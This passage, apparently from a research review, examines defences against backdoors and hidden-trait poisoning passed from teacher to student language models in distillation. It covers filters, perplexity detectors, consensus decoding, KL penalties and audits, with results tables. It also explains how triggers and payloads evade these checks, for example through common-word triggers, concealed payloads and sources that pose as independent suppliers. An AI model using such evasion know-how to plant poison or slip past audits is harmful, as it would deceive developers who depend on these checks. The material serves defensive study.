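The prompt set is the easiest place to stop a backdoor with an unusual trigger. Keeping triggered prompts out was enough to stop the simple backdoor that Sumit and colleagues tested. A developer can write the prompts in-house, or record where each one came from and search the set for strings that are rare in ordinary text. The search takes little effort, though it will also flag harmless names and product codes.

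It fails when the trigger looks ordinary, like the combination of common words that De Muri and colleagues used. Fu and colleagues used less common words, such as "orchid", but placed them in a natural background sentence. A search that flagged every such word would also flag many harmless prompts. Controlling the prompts also does nothing against the Virus Infection Attack, whose payload appears in answers to clean prompts.

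### Searching the teacher's answers

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Praise for a politician in the middle of a travel itinerary is hard to predict, so the perplexity should jump where the payload begins.

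Liang and colleagues built a detector that averages perplexity over a short sliding window and flags an example if the average shifts abruptly. They tested it on examples poisoned with the Virus Infection Attack.

| Examples | Flagged, 3-token window | 5-token window | 7-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload at a random position | 87.2% | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| Payload after a high-scoring phrase | 45.6% | 42.8% | 19.6% |
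| The same, concealed in a shell | 29.2% | 30.0% | 11.6% |
| Clean | 13.6% | 14.0% | 4.8% |

The test had as many poisoned examples as clean ones, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be on a mostly clean dataset. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 2 per cent poisoned, the 3-token version would remove about 58 of the 200 concealed payloads along with about 1,330 clean examples, so the poisoned share would fall only to 1.6 per cent.

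When poison is rare, this filter multiplies its share by $0.708/0.864 \approx 0.82$. It could therefore make a concealed payload die out only if the growth factor was below about 1.2. The most successful Virus Infection Attack had a factor of 43, which the filter would reduce to about 35. These estimates assume that the detector works as well on a teacher's output as it did on the attacker's training examples, which Liang and colleagues used to test it. A developer should also calculate perplexity with a model unrelated to the teacher, because a poisoned teacher may give its own payload a high probability.

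If the payload is fixed, a developer may find it easier to count sentences that recur in answers to unrelated prompts. This would miss poison that varies in wording, such as Chaudhari and colleagues' poems set in the United States.

### Poison that filters cannot see

*Phantom Transfer* tests filters on data with no payload to find. The researchers prompted a teacher model to love Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and to answer 52,000 ordinary instructions briefly. They then deleted any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, or that another model judged to show any fondness for it. The remaining answers were text such as a three-word definition of an API. Student models trained on them still tended to name the target as their favourite.

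One defence removed examples with unusually frequent words, and another asked a language model to judge each example. In the informed versions of these defences, the word filter could compare the dataset with a clean copy, and the judge was told the target and exactly how the attack worked. The informed judge removed every poisoned example in two earlier attacks that also relied on innocent-looking data. But against Phantom Transfer, no filter caught more than 5.8 per cent of the poison, about the same share as the filters removed from clean data by mistake.

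The table shows how often students named the target after training on data from a Gemma 3 teacher. The comparison is random deletion of 10 per cent of the examples.

| Student and defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, random deletion | 64% | 80% | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1, informed judge | 66% | 64% | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1, paraphrasing | 44% | 60% | 8% | 44% |
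| GPT-4.1 mini, random deletion | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Paraphrasing worked better than the paper suggests when it calls the effect of even the strongest defences marginal. When another model rewrote every answer, the average fell from 57 to 39 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 60 to about 33 per cent in the smaller model. But paraphrasing did little to reduce the preference for the United Kingdom, even though it removed some obviously British wording ("Bin liners" became "Trash bags").

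The researchers count eleven failed defences, including the random deletion. Four of the others look for outliers or clusters in numerical summaries of the examples. The researchers also trained a classifier for the same four targets on actual poisoned examples that no real defender would have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini but left the other three preferences at 34 to 56 per cent.

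The choice of prompts made more difference than most of the filters. In a separate test, 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts made a Gemma student name Catholicism more than half the time. With moderately open-ended prompts, the rate stayed below 20 per cent. A request for a story leaves the teacher more room to express a preference than an arithmetic problem does. A developer could therefore use its least trusted teachers only for questions with few possible answers, though this would make the training data less varied.

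### Who does the rewriting

Paraphrasing helps only if the rewriting model is clean. Blank and colleagues took a Llama model with a preference for tigers and instructed it to paraphrase an ordinary instruction dataset without changing the meaning. A student model trained on the paraphrases picked up the preference.

A developer who doesn't know which model to trust can require several to agree. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, start with datasets from different sources that are meant to teach the same skill. They fine-tune one model on each dataset, have the models jointly write new answers to all the prompts, and train a fresh student on those answers. In the simplest version, each possible next token $v$ gets the score

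$$\min_i \pi_i(v),$$

where $\pi_i(v)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives it. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. If one model gives the start of a payload a probability of 60 per cent and another gives it 0.1 per cent, the score is 0.1 per cent. Averaging the two would have given 30 per cent.

In one test, two sources both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught a different unwanted opening. The new student ended 94.1 per cent of its answers with a joke and never used either opening in 320 answers. In another test, the sources contained number lists from teachers with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. With a variant of the rule that falls back on the base model when the other models disagree, the student still ended 86.2 per cent of its answers with a joke, and its preferences for the two animals rose by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

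The main drawback is that the developer must train a model for every source and run them all to write each token. Requiring all the models to agree can also remove useful skills. When one of four sources didn't teach the joke, the models never produced it in 128 answers. Requiring only three to agree brought it back in 104, but this also lets poison through if three sources share it. When three of four sources taught bad medical advice, models under the three-vote rule gave bad advice in 36 of 80 answers.

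### Training the student

A developer can block most of what number lists carry by choosing a student whose base model differs from the teacher's. This doesn't block visible payloads, and it didn't block Phantom Transfer. After training on data from a Gemma 3 teacher, a Qwen student named Reagan in 96 per cent of answers, a Llama student in 74 per cent, and a student from the newer Gemma 4 family in 6 per cent. When the target was Catholicism instead, Qwen was the least affected, at 12 per cent, so a developer couldn't have known in advance which student was safest.

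Restarting from a clean original model removes whatever earlier generations stored in the weights, and it prevented most of the growth that Roe and colleagues saw in preference training. But the developer has to repeat the lost training, and any poison in the data remains.

Adding trusted human data dilutes poison, but it can't correct false choices by malicious raters. Dilution should work better against Phantom Transfer than against Souly and colleagues' backdoors, because Phantom Transfer's strength depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. It is hard to find enough human text that is known to be clean.

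Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose holding the student close to its base model early in training. They add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L_{\text{answers}}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{base}\,\|\,\text{student}).$$

The second term measures how far the student's token probabilities have moved from the base model's. The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

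Ordinary fine-tuning on number lists raised the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the penalty cut this increase to 0.2 points. With worked maths solutions, the penalty cut the increase from 3.3 to 0.85 points, but most of that change came from a single Gemma model. The penalty reduced the average gain in maths accuracy only slightly, from 23.0 to 22.2 points, although the gain for a Llama model fell by 7.3 points. Paraphrasing the prompts or freezing some of the student's layers worked less consistently.

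The penalty also kept a model from picking up a visible habit. A small Qwen model trained on maths solutions in French answered English questions in French 74.6 per cent of the time, averaged over training. With the penalty, the rate stayed at the original 5.5 per cent, but maths accuracy reached only 51.8 per cent, compared with 59.1 without it. Applying the penalty only in the last pass was less effective, leaving the rate at 39.1 per cent. The penalty requires an extra calculation with the base model at each training step.

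For on-policy distillation, Fu and colleagues correct the teacher's probabilities. They replace uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms, then compare the teacher's probabilities for the original and reworded prompts at every token of the student's answer. Where the probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from those for the reworded prompt, because a trigger that has lost its key word should no longer affect the teacher.

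With 2 per cent of prompts triggered, the correction reduced the attack success rate from 89.2 to 15.0 per cent. Four older defences left it between 30.8 and 55.0 per cent. The best of these was ONION, which deletes words that look out of place. The correction weakened the link to the trigger about as much as ONION did, but it produced a safer student overall. The gap between triggered and clean prompts was almost the same for both, but ONION's student gave harmful answers to 21.7 per cent of requests without the trigger, compared with 5.0 per cent for the student trained with the correction.

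A strict threshold removes more of the backdoor but also more of what the teacher has to offer.

| Threshold | Attack success rate | Instruction-following score | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 55.7% | 53.2% |
| 0.0025 (recommended) | 15.0% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| 0.01 | 31.7% | 75.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.02 | 40.0% | 78.1% | 64.3% |

### Testing the student

Sumit and colleagues' Gemma models show how an audit can miss a backdoor. Suppose a developer knows that the teacher's trigger is a two-letter string, but tests the student with it only in the middle of prompts. The student rarely refuses, so the developer wrongly concludes that distillation removed most of the backdoor. Ordinary tests seem to confirm this, because the student refuses only about 1 per cent of prompts without the string.

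The developer would reveal the backdoor by moving the string to the end of the prompt, where it makes the student refuse most of the time. The developer should next try other two-letter strings in the same place. These caused refusals about 17 per cent of the time on average, so the student is reacting mainly to this string rather than to any odd ending. The developer can also train a control student on the same examples without the teacher. Here the control also learned the backdoor, so replacing the teacher would not be enough unless the developer also deleted the triggered examples.

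Whether a trait without a trigger shows up can also depend on the wording of the test. Vo and colleagues' student models stopped mentioning owls when the system prompt was empty. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences learned from worked solutions rarely showed up under standard questions. They appeared more often when the question included a request for step-by-step reasoning, as the training prompts had. An audit should therefore include the training system prompt, an empty one, and questions in the format of the training data.

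Yanagisawa and colleagues saw preferences rise and then disappear during training, so a test of the final model is weak evidence about an earlier saved version that someone else might use as a teacher. Preferences, especially those that were already strong, also shifted when the training data came from a neutral teacher. Without a comparison student trained on neutral data, a developer could mistake this drift for poison.

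Asking the models direct questions exposed the simpler version of Phantom Transfer. A judge model flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30 per cent of the evaluations of a clean one. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones for either version.

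Inspecting activations can reveal a trait that the answers don't show, as Vo and colleagues' probe did, but the developer has to know what to look for. Egan and colleagues avoid this by looking at changes in the weights. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher, such as number lists, maths solutions and news summaries. The skills learned should differ between datasets, while a trait of the teacher should change the weights in much the same way each time. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ describes how the changes vary between datasets, the suspected trait lies in the direction

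$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

In effect, this divides each direction's average by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 units to four models, and a skill contributes 0, 0, 6 and 6. The skill has a larger average than the trait (3 versus 1) but also a much larger variance (9 versus 0.01). The method therefore gives the trait a weight of 100 and the skill a weight of 0.33.

When Egan and colleagues greatly exaggerated this direction in a student, the student began naming the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, which revealed the trait. Removing the right amount of the direction suppressed the preference with little effect on performance. The method requires a separate training run for each dataset, and it always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait. They tested it only on animal preferences in one Qwen model.

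### Attackers who know the defences

Attackers can already evade rare-string searches by using common words, the perplexity detector by concealing the payload, and content filters by using Phantom Transfer. The newer defences haven't yet been tested against poison designed to defeat them, but some have obvious weaknesses.

Fu and colleagues' correction replaces only uncommon words, so a trigger made of common words would remain in the reworded prompt. The teacher's two sets of probabilities would then probably match, and the backdoor would pass. Narang and colleagues' method assumes that the sources are independent, but one attacker could pose as several suppliers, or honest suppliers could all have used the same poisoned teacher.

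Egan and colleagues' method works only if a trait affects every dataset in a similar way. They argue that a trait passed on erratically is less of a threat. But a backdoor is meant to appear only in certain conditions, and they leave backdoors to future work. Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty protects a student only if its starting model is clean. In continual training, the penalty could help preserve poison from the previous generation. Yanagisawa and colleagues also failed to transmit misalignment reliably in their models, so they couldn't test whether the penalty stops it.

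None of these studies follows a defence beyond the first student or tests the combination that seems most sensible for a long chain: controlled prompts, answers rewritten by a trusted model, and a restart from a clean base in every generation. A developer can't simply multiply the results for single defences, because two defences may miss the same poison. Suppose two filters each let half of a payload through and discard nothing else. If their mistakes are independent, a quarter gets past both, and a payload with a growth factor of 3 shrinks by a quarter per generation while it is rare. If they miss the same examples, half gets through and the payload grows by 50 per cent per generation.
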